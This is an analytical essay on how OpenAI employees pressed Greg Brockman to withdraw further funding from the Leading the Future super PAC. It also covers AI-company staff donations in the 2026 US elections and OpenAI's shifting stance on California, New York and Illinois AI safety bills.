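The group's methods made the association more embarrassing. In May the journalist Taylor Lorenz reported in WIRED that marketing agencies working on behalf of Build American AI were offering influencers deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video about the threat of Chinese AI. One of the agencies had made her an offer. The week before, Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had caught Build American AI paying a contractor that used AI-generated "journalists" to attack critics of the industry. Leading the Future said that an outside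 vendor had done this without its knowledge and that it had dropped the vendor.

OpenAI's denials got firmer as more stories appeared. In May one spokesman told the New York Times that the company and the super PAC were separate entities. Another spokesperson told WIRED that OpenAI had no corporate affiliation with either group and had given them no "funding or any other support".

The same month, staff took the matter to Lehane in person. Transformer's account of the meeting relies on one unnamed employee, who said staff had been raising concerns with the global affairs team for weeks about the super PAC and some of OpenAI's own policy work. At the tense meeting, they pressed the company to explain its relationship with Leading the Future. Nobody has published the meeting's date, its attendance or Lehane's answers.

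I believe the outline of this account, because OpenAI published more or less what the employees had asked for shortly afterwards, and two employees then discussed the result under their own names. The word "tense" comes from one person. By this account, the request was modest, since staff asked OpenAI to make its relationship with the group clear and did not ask Brockman to stop giving.

### The statement of June 1

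Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, gave employees a preview of the company's answer on June 1, according to Lovely. OpenAI said in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), published the same day, that it had given nothing to super PACs, candidates or campaigns and had no employee-funded PAC. It promised to be open about any change.

OpenAI wrote that the Brockmans had acted in a personal capacity, and that the company did not direct Leading the Future's activities or "have visibility into their operations". It put one sentence in bold: "No outside political group speaks for OpenAI or represents our company's views." It also said that groups campaigning on AI should be honest about whom they represent and should not use astroturfing, meaning paid campaigns presented as spontaneous public opinion. OpenAI did not say there that Leading the Future had broken these rules,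 but the stories in May had suggested that it had.

Jason Wolfe, an alignment researcher, was happy with the statement and added that he disliked a lot of what he had heard about the group. Shantanu Jain, another technical researcher, thought the post was useful because people could now show it to congressional staff.

Transformer's reporting soon cast some doubt on OpenAI's account. OpenAI had not mentioned Lehane's part in founding the group, and had written that the company had no say in the group's work. Nathan Leamer, a senior person in the network as executive director of Build American AI, had described things differently. On May 3 he texted Transformer that four entities funded his project and that "OpenAI is just one of them". When Transformer later asked how the leaders divided the work, he replied that "the corporate funders all have a say" but dealt directly with Moffatt and Vlasto.

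Both organisations rejected this. Jesse Hunt, Leading the Future's spokesman, said that neither the super PACs nor the nonprofits had "ever received funding from OpenAI", and that Moffatt and Vlasto alone made every decision about candidates, policy and operations. OpenAI's spokesperson said that neither the company nor the Brockmans had donated to Build American AI or been involved with it.

I think the most likely explanation of the texts is that Leamer knew a few big backers paid for the network and used "OpenAI" as shorthand for its president, as the congressional offices did. If so, the texts don't show that any company money changed hands. They do show that the head of the group's nonprofit made no distinction between OpenAI and Brockman, which was the confusion that staff had asked the company to clear up. His remark that funders "have a say" is harder to explain away, because it concerns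 influence, and a donor who gives $25 million personally can have as much influence as a company.

OpenAI's statement was also incomplete about nonprofits. The company said it had not given to super PACs, candidates or campaigns, but did not mention 501(c)(4) groups, the only kind of recipient where a gift could stay hidden. Lehane's February memo and the spokesperson's reply to Transformer both covered these groups, so I suspect the omission was loose drafting.

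Days after the statement, Build American AI admitted that one of its outside vendors had been running anonymous accounts on X that Lorenz and Johnston had exposed. Obsolete describes two, "Doomers are dumb" and "John Doomer", which pretended to be on opposite sides of the argument. "John Doomer" posed as a furious opponent of AI and posted a picture of an assault rifle two weeks before an attack on Sam Altman's property. Another of its posts compared Altman to a caterpillar that murders insects. So a vendor for a network that OpenAI's president had helped pay for was publishing menacing posts about OpenAI's chief executive, apparently to make critics of AI look dangerous. OpenAI had condemned this kind of astroturfing that same week.

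### What Brockman told the staff

Ten days after the statement, Brockman wrote to staff on Slack that he felt "terrible" that Leading the Future kept reflecting on the company and had become "so much of a distraction for people here". According to Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*, he added that he had been "thinking hard about how to turn the ship on it". He and Anna had given $25 million and had "no plans to donate more at this time".

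The New York Times obtained the message. Leading the Future and a representative of the Brockmans declined to comment on it. The message is the strongest leaked evidence because news reports have quoted it at length and nobody has disputed the text.

Semafor reported Slack messages containing the arguments that staff made around this time. *خوفاً من نزوح الكفاءات إلى "أنثروبيك* (2026), a summary in the Arabic-language newspaper Emarat Al Youm, describes two of them. Employees warned management that the group's aggressive politics were damaging OpenAI's reputation, and that researchers might leave for rivals such as Anthropic, which takes a stricter line on safety. Management conceded the point about reputation.

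An executive could accept either argument without changing his mind about regulation. Even one who thought every state AI bill was a mistake could agree that the donations were hurting the company's goodwill and might drive employees away.

Emarat Al Youm describes a wave of anger among engineers and researchers but doesn't say how many objected. A few dozen people can fill a company chat channel, so I wouldn't infer from the messages that most of OpenAI's staff, or even most of its researchers, objected.

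Brockman's reply also went less far than the later headlines suggested. He did not ask for the first $25 million back or criticise the group's positions, and the words "at this time" left him free to give again. The public went on assuming for more than three months that the other half of the $50 million was coming.

During those months, staff kept acting as if the matter were unsettled. In July, as Stan noted, some of them announced plans to give Guardrails Alliance more than $200,000 between them. Brockman had told staff a month earlier that he had no plans to make further donations, so theirs don't appear to have caused his retreat, although the order in which the news came out can give that impression.

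### Did the staff force it?

Some evidence suggests that staff influenced the decision to cancel the gift. Brockman addressed his message to employees, apologised to them, and said that the distraction "for people here" was what troubled him. He sent it a few weeks after the meeting with Lehane and ten days after a statement that staff had asked for. Guardrails Alliance, which has an interest in saying so, credited pressure from inside and outside OpenAI. Curi also described the cancelled gift as an example of researchers' influence over executives.

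The second $25 million was due by the end of March but had not arrived by then. The meeting with Lehane was more than a month later, and the worst stories about the group's tactics also came afterward, so neither caused the initial delay. The cause could have been the unease that WIRED reported in February, the QuitGPT campaign, a change in the couple's finances, or slowness. Nobody involved has explained it.

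Brockman's defenders could point to an interview in May in which he said he did not agree with all of the group's spending decisions, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Stan. He had also written on X in 2025 that "being pro-AI does not mean being anti-regulation".

His phrase about turning the ship also fits this account, because it sounds like he hoped to change the group's course. The group did change course that spring. Transformer noted that Build American AI endorsed Illinois's SB 315 shortly after OpenAI did, and that Leading the Future came out in favour of New York's RAISE Act. A donor who wanted that change might well hold back $25 million until he got it. This is a guess, and there's no direct evidence that Brockman asked the group for anything.

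Even if he did have doubts, I think they were partly a result of pressure from the staff. By May, employees had been complaining for weeks, and newspapers were covering the group's conduct. Someone who works every day among people who dislike how his money is being spent will tend to develop reservations about it. I'd give his concerns more weight if he had voiced them in 2025, before anyone at OpenAI had complained.

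A third explanation, which gives the staff less credit, is that by the autumn Leading the Future had become a burden to anybody linked with it. Yildirim argues this well. The public had turned against AI and data centres, and candidates in both parties were calling for stricter rules. A Politico story called the group "the Death Star" of AI politics, and about a hundred Democratic campaign staffers signed an open letter urging party leaders to refuse its money.

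Representative Greg Casar, chair of the Congressional Progressive Caucus, claimed the retreat as a win for outside pressure. Common Dreams' *'Stand With the People'* reports a post in which he wrote that progressives had worked to make the group "as toxic as AIPAC", the pro-Israel lobby, and that a big donor was now backing out.

Most of this came too late to explain the June message. The Politico story appeared on July 26 and the staffers' letter in September. In July, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, which did much to sour the public mood. Casar was reacting in late September to something Brockman had written on June 11. The outside pressure at the time of the message came from QuitGPT, the row over the attacks on Alex Bores, and the reporting by Lorenz, Johnston and Transformer. That was a fair amount of pressure, but much less than Yildirim describes.

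The two best comparisons with other donors point in opposite directions. Andreessen Horowitz and its founders faced the same headlines and doubled their contributions, from $25 million in 2025 to $50 million. That suggests bad publicity alone was not enough to make a donor stop giving, and that something about Brockman's position at OpenAI made the difference. Unlike OpenAI, a venture capital firm has no large staff of AI researchers who might walk out.

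Meta, on the other hand, took back $25 million of the $65 million it had committed to its own super PACs, with refunds starting in July, according to a New York Times report relayed by The Daily Beast's *Zuckerberg’s $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (2026). Meta called the refunds "adjustments" and would not explain them. The report mentions no staff revolt, so at least one big AI donor seems to have cut its spending for reasons other than employee pressure. However, Meta had created and controlled these groups, so it could cut their funding more quietly than it could break a promise to someone else's group.

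I think the staff were the main reason Brockman said in June that he would stop, and that the political climate better explains why he had not changed his mind by the end of September. The missed payment in March suggests that the staff were pressing a donor who was already hesitating. I am only moderately confident in this, because the evidence on what was said inside the company comes almost entirely from leaks, and people who leak messages from an internal campaign tend to want it to look successful. An account from Brockman or Lehane of why the first-quarter payment never went out could change my view.

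### What the retreat left in place

Leading the Future kept spending the Brockmans' first donation in the general election. Its network of committees raised $75.1 million, according to Citation Needed, a project that tracks political spending, so the missing $25 million would have added about a third.

In *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (October 21, 2026), Reuters counted at least 48 House and Senate races in which the super PAC Brockman funds was active. Brockman had by then signed a voluntary White House agreement on AI safety on OpenAI's behalf, promising to work with independent auditors. Charlie Blaettler of Guardrails Alliance said that industry leaders like these wanted to "pay lip service to regulation" while their super PAC opposed the candidates who would write it. Hunt did not address the Brockmans' donation, but said the group was looking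 for members of Congress who would advance a "strong, responsible national regulatory AI framework".

OpenAI also kept working through outside groups. Yildirim cites an Axios report that it is among the backers of the American Infrastructure Alliance, a new body that will work with local politicians on standards for data centres and try to prevent moratoriums on building them. In June the company had promised to make its case "directly, transparently, and in our own name". Openly supporting such a group doesn't break that promise, but the staff who asked for clarity in May may ask the same questions about the next organisation.

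If OpenAI staff led Brockman to withhold $25 million by speaking out, they affected far more money that way than through their own donations. The $25 million was about 125 times the $200,000 that OpenAI employees said they would give to Guardrails Alliance.

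## How much have employees given, to whom, and with what result?

Guardrails Alliance received about a third of what OpenAI staff had given by mid-July 2026 to groups and candidates that favour stricter AI rules. Dream NYC, the super PAC that backed Alex Bores, received almost as much. OpenAI staff also gave about $220,000 directly to three candidates who had written state AI laws: Bores in New York, Scott Wiener in California and Manny Rutinel in Colorado. Anthropic staff gave to the same three candidates and, in total, gave about six times as much.

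| Recipient | OpenAI staff, to mid-July 2026 | Anthropic staff, to October 17, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrails Alliance | over $215,000 | none listed |
| Dream NYC | $200,000 | $790,000 |
| Public First's three super PACs | at least $5,000 | $2.36 million |
| Alex Bores's campaign | $86,000 | $263,000 |
| Scott Wiener's campaign | $93,000 | $202,000 |
| Manny Rutinel's campaign | about $41,000 | $192,000 |
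| Total | about $640,000 | about $3.8 million |

The OpenAI figures come mostly from Mission Local, a San Francisco news site that reviewed federal filings covering January 2025 to June 2026, and from Fearn's *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (2026). The Rutinel figure is Fearn's $220,000 minus Mission Local's totals for Bores and Wiener.

The Anthropic column comes from the *Anthropic* page of Transformer's campaign finance tracker, excluding the $1 million that Dario Amodei gave as chief executive. The page also lists $360,000 for AnthroPAC and about $123,000 for four other candidates, which brings the staff total to $4.29 million. Committees had until December 3 to file their post-election reports, so the final totals will probably be somewhat higher.

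Greg and Anna Brockman gave $25 million to Leading the Future, about 39 times what OpenAI staff gave to all the recipients in the table. Google DeepMind employees gave at least $320,000 to federal races, according to Mission Local. Together with the staff of the other two companies, they gave about $5.3 million, roughly a fifth of what the Brockmans gave.

### A few donors gave most of it

Anthropic staff had made 302 donations worth more than $880,000 by the end of March 2026, according to Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms*. The mean was above $12,500 per donor, which implies about 70 donors. The median was $6,500, just under the $7,000 maximum for one candidate.

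A few large donors raise the mean far above the median. The top three gave $146,000, $87,000 and $52,000, together about a third of the total. Without them, the mean falls to about $8,900. If the largest donor gave all $146,000 directly to candidates, the money went to at least 21 campaigns, because each could accept no more than $7,000 of it.

The cap on campaign donations kept employees' giving fairly even. Donations to super PACs have no cap, and once employees began funding them on a large scale, a few people gave more than everyone else combined. By October 2026, five Anthropic employees had given $3.14 million of the $4.29 million (73%) through super PACs alone. They were Peter Lofgren (just over $1 million), Daniel Ziegler ($790,000), Jan Leike ($600,000), Shauna Kravec ($500,000) and Nicholas Joseph ($250,000). Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, left OpenAI after saying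 that it put "shiny products" ahead of safety.

Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, an OpenAI research engineer who has worked on reducing AI's harms to society, gave at least $428,000, two-thirds of the OpenAI column. That included $200,000 of the roughly $215,000 reported for Guardrails Alliance, $200,000 to Dream NYC and $28,000 to the three candidates. Three of his colleagues, Gabriel Wu, Julie Steele and Jason Wolfe, gave Guardrails $5,000 each, and the group said at least three more employees would appear in later filings.

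According to Fearn, Cerón Uribe told WIRED that four years of safety research could be wasted unless it led to rules that hold companies accountable. At Google DeepMind, too, one engineer, Kate Woolverton, gave $250,000 of the $320,000.

Far fewer employees donated than signed petitions. In July, 330 OpenAI employees signed "Pacing the Frontier", but Mission Local counted only 17 who had given to Wiener and 16 who had given to Bores, and many probably gave to both. At Anthropic, 533 employees signed and 45 gave to Bores. Signing is free and open to foreign nationals, most of whom cannot legally donate.

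The donors differ from staff as a whole. Transformer reported that many of the largest donors at OpenAI seemed to work on safety. It also found public threads on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, urging readers to support particular candidates, including Bores and Wiener. These appeals may explain why so many donors chose the same few campaigns. Zhao Li, who studies corporate political activity at New York University, described the donors to Mission Local as "a subset of workers that have strong political opinions" and the money to act on them.

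Nearly all OpenAI employees who gave money over AI policy gave to the side that wants stricter rules. As of early June, the tracker's OpenAI page showed no employee other than Brockman giving to Leading the Future. This is some evidence about staff opinion, but an engineer who agreed with Brockman had little reason to add $5,000 to his $25 million. The donations show that a few dozen people cared a great deal, but not what their several thousand colleagues think.

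### Two groups that staff helped to fund

Guardrails Alliance says it is backed by tech workers, but its finances only partly support this. Its super PAC had raised $741,778 by June 30, 2026, according to Fearn. Cerón Uribe and Wu, the two OpenAI donors in that filing, gave 28% of that total. If the group started with about $5 million, most of that money was either in its nonprofit arm or only promised.

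*AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reported that the super PAC and the nonprofit had together raised $11.7 million by mid-October. The $215,000 from OpenAI staff would be less than 2% of that. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide from the Higher Ground Institute, lists two unions among the funders, the American Federation of Teachers and the American Association of University Professors. On the public evidence, staff at frontier developers helped Guardrails more by lending it credibility than by giving it money. Other tech workers may have given to the nonprofit, which does not have to name its donors.

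Dream NYC fits the description "employee-funded" much better. Ziegler created it and was its only donor in 2025. By June 2026 he had given it $790,000. With Cerón Uribe's $200,000, the two researchers gave $990,000, equal to about 40% of the roughly $2.48 million the group spent supporting Bores. Gage reports that staff of the trading firm Jane Street also gave.

### How to read the filings, and how people misread them

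On June 8, 2026, Lofgren gave $999,900 to the Public First super PAC. The committee listed him in its second-quarter report, which it filed with the FEC at 11:10 p.m. on July 15, the day of the deadline. Transformer's software then picked up the donation. According to Transformer's *About This Tracker*, the software checks for new filings every six hours, groups different versions of an employer's name under one company, and traces donations made through an intermediary to the final recipient.

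Other gifts in that report, like Amodei's $1 million, came to light after Bores had lost his primary. Eight people supplied all but $250 of the $3.41 million that Public First received in the quarter. Six worked at Anthropic, one at OpenAI and one at Google DeepMind. The seven besides Amodei gave a total of $2.4 million between June 8 and June 22, before the Democratic primary on June 23.

Lofgren's entry also shows the effect of the rule that committees needn't name donors who give $200 or less. The filing puts his giving for the year at exactly $1 million, but the tracker shows $999,900. The missing $100 was presumably an earlier gift too small for the committee to list. The rule affects the count of donors more than the total given. If 500 employees gave $200 each and none were named, the total would be only $100,000 too low.

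Incorrect employer listings cause larger errors, especially at OpenAI, where the totals are smaller. Donors report their own employer, and campaigns or donation websites may keep using outdated answers. Transformer found $17,500 listed under OpenAI from someone who had left for Anthropic in 2024, nearly 6% of the roughly $300,000 it had counted for OpenAI staff by the end of March. The tracker's Anthropic page also lists "Daniel Ziegler" and "Ziegler Daniel" as separate donors to Dream NYC, with $240,000 and $550,000, so anyone skimming the list would underestimate how much he gave.

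A total for "employees" is misleading if it includes the company's president. On June 4, 2026, Transformer's *OpenAI* page showed $12.60 million in employee donations to federal candidates, but $12.5 million of that was OpenAI president Brockman's gift to Leading the Future, which is not a candidate. Everyone else at OpenAI had given $103,550, nearly all of it to Wiener and Bores. The page also left out Anna Brockman's $12.5 million, presumably because the tracker sorts donations by the donor's employer.

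Other counts have different gaps:

- Citation Needed's *Beneficiaries* page in November showed only $1 million going from the AI industry to the Public First super PAC. That matches Amodei's gift, so the page apparently left out the other Anthropic donors.
- Citation Needed's *Networks* page in July showed the Public First network raising $9.2 million and spending $20.8 million. Committees must report large advertising purchases within a day or two but report donations monthly or quarterly, so spending can appear well before the money that paid for it.
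- The Western Journal's *OpenAI Employees Dropped More Than $296K on Democrats While Republicans Got Nothing*, from a conservative outlet, put Anthropic staff giving at about $1.6 million for the second quarter. Public First's own filing shows $2.15 million from Anthropic staff in those months, even without Amodei.

The Western Journal also reported that Google staff donated $608,000 and Meta staff $245,000 in the second quarter. It could not tell how many of these donors worked on AI. Both companies employ a great many people who don't, so the totals are weak evidence of what AI researchers want.

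Fearn, using records compiled by Transformer, lists $14,000 from Cerón Uribe to Wiener's campaign, twice the legal maximum, and doesn't explain the excess. Transformer may have counted the same $7,000 twice, for instance once from the campaign's report and once from a donation website's. Or he may have given too much, in which case the campaign would have had to refund the excess or, with the couple's written consent, attribute it to his spouse. If the second $7,000 is an error, his total falls only slightly, to $421,000.

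Transformer has financial ties to one side of the dispute. Its main donor is Coefficient Giving, a philanthropy that funds AI safety groups and, according to Curi, has close ties to executives at Anthropic. Coefficient Giving employees also donated to Bores and Wiener. Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us* discloses that the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, funds Transformer's publisher.

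The tracker's numbers agree closely with other sources. Mission Local separately counted $254,000 from Anthropic staff to Bores, against the tracker's later $263,000, and the tracker matches Public First's filing to the dollar. Transformer's commentary, such as its suggestion that these donations could be AI safety's "secret weapon", warrants more caution.

### The New York primary

Bores ran for Congress in New York's 12th district, in Manhattan, where the Democratic nominee almost always wins in November. His primary was the first race in which the two AI networks spent large sums against each other. Leading the Future spent about $8.2 million to oppose him, while groups that favour stricter rules spent more than $19 million to support him. Most of that support came from Public First's network, which spent $15 million according to NDTV Profit. Dream NYC added $2.48 million and Guardrails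 Alliance nearly $300,000.

On June 23 Bores narrowly lost to Micah Lasher, a fellow state legislator, who won with 39% of the vote. In his victory speech, Lasher told the AI companies "I won't be taking my cues from either of you" on protecting children, jobs and the environment (Rogelberg, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*).

Bores lost with $19 million in outside support, against about $18 million on the other side. The $18 million combines Leading the Future's money with $10 million that the former mayor Michael Bloomberg contributed in support of Lasher. Without Bloomberg's money, Bores would appear to have had more than twice as much as his opponents. Observers had also expected Lasher to win. The race is therefore poor evidence either that attack advertising beat Bores or that the $19 million was useless, since he might have lost by much more without it.

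Leading the Future's ads attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, a data analytics company with immigration enforcement contracts. Public First's millions in support then gave his opponents another line of attack, that he was beholden to billionaires. This is one reason to think the $340,000 or so that Anthropic and OpenAI staff had given directly to his campaign by June 30 was worth more per dollar than the outside money. Brendan Steinhauser, a political strategist who runs an AI safety advocacy group, told Transformer that a campaign can use direct donations to pay its own staff and control its own message. An outside group's mistakes can hurt a candidate who had no say in them. But the direct gifts were less than 2% of what outside groups spent for Bores.

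Leading the Future could fairly say that it had helped remove a lawmaker who wrote a tough AI bill, but Lasher promised to pursue much the same AI agenda. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google policy executive who now runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that the Public First side had wanted to be able to say it had elected a champion of AI regulation. He thought both networks were mostly trying to show other politicians what happens to people who push for regulation.

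Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund and donates to the side opposing Leading the Future, told Curi that he began giving over AI after seeing that group's early fundraising, because he didn't want politicians to be afraid to speak. NDTV Profit reported that the defeat itself mobilised AI safety advocates.

The records show no such surge among Anthropic staff after the primary. The tracker's page for October 17 lists the same six gifts to the Public First super PAC, including Amodei's, that the committee had reported for June. Ziegler's total for Dream NYC also stayed at $790,000. The big donors seem to have been funding one race, although some may have switched to the nonprofit, where their gifts would not be public.

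### The November results

Wiener and Rutinel, the other two candidates who received the most from staff, both won seats in the House. Staff of the two companies had given about $295,000 to Wiener's campaign and $233,000 to Rutinel's. Rutinel made his record on state AI laws central to his campaign, according to Politico (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*).

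Anthropic staff also gave $17,500 to Representative Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, who narrowly won her March primary with the help of more than $1.6 million from a Public First super PAC. In Michigan, staff gave $63,000 to Mallory McMorrow and $28,600 to Abdul El-Sayed, who were competing for the Democratic Senate nomination. Leike and Ziegler each gave both candidates the $7,000 maximum, so they evidently cared more about having an ally in the seat than about which of the two won.

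It is hard to say how much the money helped, because Democrats did extremely well everywhere, taking more than 40 House seats from Republicans. Public First backed candidates in both parties, and their results mostly followed party lines. Gage lists four Democrats from its slate who won, including Wiener and Rutinel, and four Republicans who lost. The exception among the Republicans was Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, who won.

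Wiener's San Francisco seat would elect a Democrat in any year, so the money could only influence which one. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, a summary of TechCrunch reporting, says that Public First passed $3 million to a committee supporting him. That was about ten times what staff gave his campaign.

Public opinion moved the same way. In June Kovacevich doubted that voters cared much about AI, and it ranked 29th of 39 issues in importance in a survey by Blue Rose Research. By November 56% of voters told the NBC exit poll that AI and data centres had been a crucial or major factor in their vote, and data centres lost 40 of 41 local ballot measures. The two surveys asked different questions, but in November public opinion was clearly on the side of candidates who promised to rein in AI, and staff donations had little to do with that.

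All five candidates that Guardrails Alliance opposed in the general election lost, which made it look like the most successful group. But four of those defeats are very weak evidence of its influence, because Senator Jon Husted of Ohio and the House candidates Aaron Flint, Jay Feely and Laurie Buckhout were Republicans running in a Democratic wave. Husted's race had also drawn tens of millions of dollars from the crypto industry alone.

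The fifth, Representative Jimmy Gomez of Los Angeles, was a sitting Democrat, so the national swing can't explain his loss, although a general dislike of incumbents might. Guardrails spent more than $1 million against Gomez and Flint and another $300,000 for Angela Gonzalez-Torres, who beat Gomez. If money from AI staff's allies changed any result in November, this race is a good candidate.

This race also annoyed other Democrats the most. The campaign arm of the Congressional Hispanic Caucus defended Gomez as someone who had been fighting for AI safeguards. Some Democrats told Guardrails that opposing members of their party could help elect Republicans who were less willing to regulate. Before the election, Shaunna Thomas, the group's executive director, told Curi that success would mean that candidates who took AI industry money and opposed real regulation lost, and that people saw the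 money as a central reason. Politicians may well conclude from the results that the money was a central reason, whether or not it was.

### Why win rates prove so little

The Leading the Future network backed 48 candidates for Congress, and 41 of them (85%) won, with two races still undecided when NDTV Profit counted. The Public First network backed 17, and 10 of them (59%) won.

*How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows how safe races can inflate success rates. A spokesman for the crypto group Fairshake claimed a success rate of about 92%. White found that the group's candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races. About half of the $154.5 million Fairshake spent went to candidates who lost.

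A group's win rate depends mostly on how many safe candidates it supports. If a group gives small sums to 40 candidates who can't lose, then enters eight close races and loses seven, it can still report 41 wins out of 48, the same record as Leading the Future.

By March, Leading the Future's Republican affiliate had spent $747,550 on Chris Gober and $511,025 on Jessica Steinmann, two Texas candidates endorsed by Donald Trump. Both won more than half the vote and avoided a run-off, while all three Texas candidates that Public First backed went to run-offs. Transformer's interpretation was that Leading the Future backed sure winners so it could claim their victories, while Public First spent where its money might change the result.

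Leading the Future backed candidates in three competitive general-election races in November, and all three lost, according to Gage. They were Flint in Montana, Buckhout in North Carolina, and Senator Darline Graham in South Carolina, on whom it and an allied committee spent $4.8 million. Its best result in a contested seat was probably the win by Jared Moskowitz, a Florida Democrat it had supported in the primaries, over a Republican backed by Public First.

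A group's record in close races is better evidence than its overall win rate, but it still doesn't measure the effect of the money. That would require an estimate of how each candidate would have done without it. Groups also choose whom to help, often after seeing polls, so a candidate's funding and chances tend to rise together. The same problem applies to donations by AI staff. Two of their three favoured candidates won, but that is only three races, and their candidate lost the race where they concentrated most of their money.

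A group that wants access or loyalty can have good reason to spend on safe seats, since a grateful member of Congress has a vote whether or not the race was close. But loyalty isn't guaranteed. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements supporting Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida and then came out in favour of state AI rules that the group's funders oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat who was one of the group's main beneficiaries, called for "federal guardrails" after the election.

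AI staff took less risk on this point because they mostly funded people who had already written the laws they wanted. Wiener and Rutinel will almost certainly push for federal rules. But they are two of 435 House members, and as Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out after the election, AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. Apart from the Michigan primary, AI staff had sent little of their recorded money to Senate races.

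## Did staff pressure change OpenAI's position on regulation?

Donations to candidates affect policy slowly, if at all. Staff can also try to change their own company's lobbying, and OpenAI's did change. It opposed California's SB 1047 in August 2024. By September 2026 it was backing four new California bills, asking the state to strengthen SB 53, and supporting mandatory federal audits. Staff probably helped cause one change, the switch from one Illinois bill to another in May 2026. The later changes had more to do with the Hugging Face breach and with laws that were going to pass regardless of what OpenAI did.

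### From SB 1047 to SB 53

OpenAI objected to SB 1047 mainly because it was a state bill. In a letter to the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, OpenAI (2024) supported the goal of deploying frontier systems safely but wanted federal policy "rather than a patchwork of state laws". Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, argued that federal agencies should handle chemical, biological and nuclear risks because they have the expertise, while states could deal with matters like hiring bias and deepfakes. He also warned that engineers would leave California.

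DailyAI's *Whistleblowers criticize OpenAI's opposition to AI safety bill* (2024) reported that two former OpenAI researchers criticized the company's stance within days. In September, 15 people at OpenAI signed the statement supporting the bill. OpenAI did not change its position, so dissent on that scale was not enough by itself.

In 2025 OpenAI went further and asked for protection from state rules. In March it urged the Trump administration to preempt state AI laws, and it supported the ten-year moratorium on such laws that the Senate later removed. In August, while SB 53 was pending, the company's policy chief, Chris Lehane, wrote to Governor Newsom. *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025) asked California to treat a developer as complying with state requirements once it had signed the European Union's code of practice for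 AI or a safety agreement with a US agency. OpenAI was already working with the federal testing centre and had just announced that it would sign the European code, so under this proposal it would have satisfied California's rules by doing what it had already agreed to do.

Newsom signed SB 53 that September. OpenAI had not endorsed it, according to Fortune (2025), but said it was pleased that the law created a path towards "harmonization with the federal government". Meta put out a similar statement.

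OpenAI later described its conduct in this period more favorably. In September 2026 Lehane listed SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act among the laws the company "has supported". But Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reported that the company had lobbied against SB 53. OpenAI made a polite statement after the governor signed the bill, which most people would not call support. The company says it worked with New York's lawmakers on the RAISE Act, and the law it now praises is the version Governor Hochul weakened before signing.

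### The Illinois liability bill and its replacement

By April 2026 OpenAI was backing a state bill, SB 3444, which the Illinois Democrat Bill Cunningham had introduced on February 4. It would have protected frontier developers from liability for "critical harms". These were disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or caused more than $1 billion in property damage, including attacks with biological or nuclear weapons that a model had helped someone make. According to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026), the protection applied only if the developer had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety plan. Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*, pointed out that the bill had no way to enforce the plan.

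If a model helped a terrorist make a pathogen that killed 200 people, the victims' families could try to show under ordinary law that the developer had been careless. Under SB 3444 they would have had to prove that it acted recklessly or on purpose, which is much harder. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that for highly dangerous activities the company's state of mind typically doesn't matter. Gabriel Weil of Touro University called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible".

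OpenAI argued that SB 3444 would reduce serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology. Anthropic opposed the bill as a "get-out-of-jail-free card" and backed a rival bill, SB 3261, with incident reporting and liability for harm to children. Legal experts told Munis that SB 3444 was unlikely to pass.

Transformer reported that OpenAI employees were also disappointed with the company's support for SB 3444. Within weeks, OpenAI dropped its support for that bill and endorsed SB 315, a much stronger one. It announced the endorsement on May 13 in its policy newsletter, *Intelligence as a Utility*. OpenAI said it supported SB 315 because the bill focused on the most capable models and the worst harms, and because it closely matched the laws of California and New York. The newsletter does not mention SB 3444 or any new discovery about the company's models.

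SB 315 requires frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, issue transparency reports, report critical safety incidents and register with the state. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year must also hire an independent auditor annually, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The auditor checks whether the company is following its own framework (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Show Your Work*, 2026), so a developer that promises little could pass easily.

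The bill was likely to pass when OpenAI endorsed it. The Illinois House passed it two weeks later, on May 27 (Perlo, 2026, *Illinois Legislature passes historic AI bill that would require third-party safety audits*). According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), the House vote was unanimous and the Senate vote nearly so. OpenAI's change of position may have won some of those votes, since legislators find it easier to vote for a bill when the industry isn't fighting it.

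This is the best evidence that staff changed OpenAI's position on a particular bill. They objected to the liability shield, and the company then abandoned it. But the timing is uncertain, because the May meeting at which staff confronted Lehane may have come after the endorsement. OpenAI also gave up little by abandoning the bill, which was probably going to fail and which a competitor and law professors had already publicly attacked.

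### What changed after the Hugging Face breach

Two months after endorsing SB 315, OpenAI wanted states to go no further. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, published on July 15, Lehane (2026) praised California, New York and Illinois for passing similar laws. He called this "reverse federalism," in which states copy one another until Congress adopts their common rules for the whole country. But he warned that extra provisions would bring "policy creep" and a patchwork of rules, and said states should leave highly technical reviews to federal experts.

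In 2024, Kwon had also complained about a patchwork of state laws. OpenAI's goal, a single national standard, had hardly changed in two years, but the company now accepted state laws as a way to reach it, provided they were very similar.

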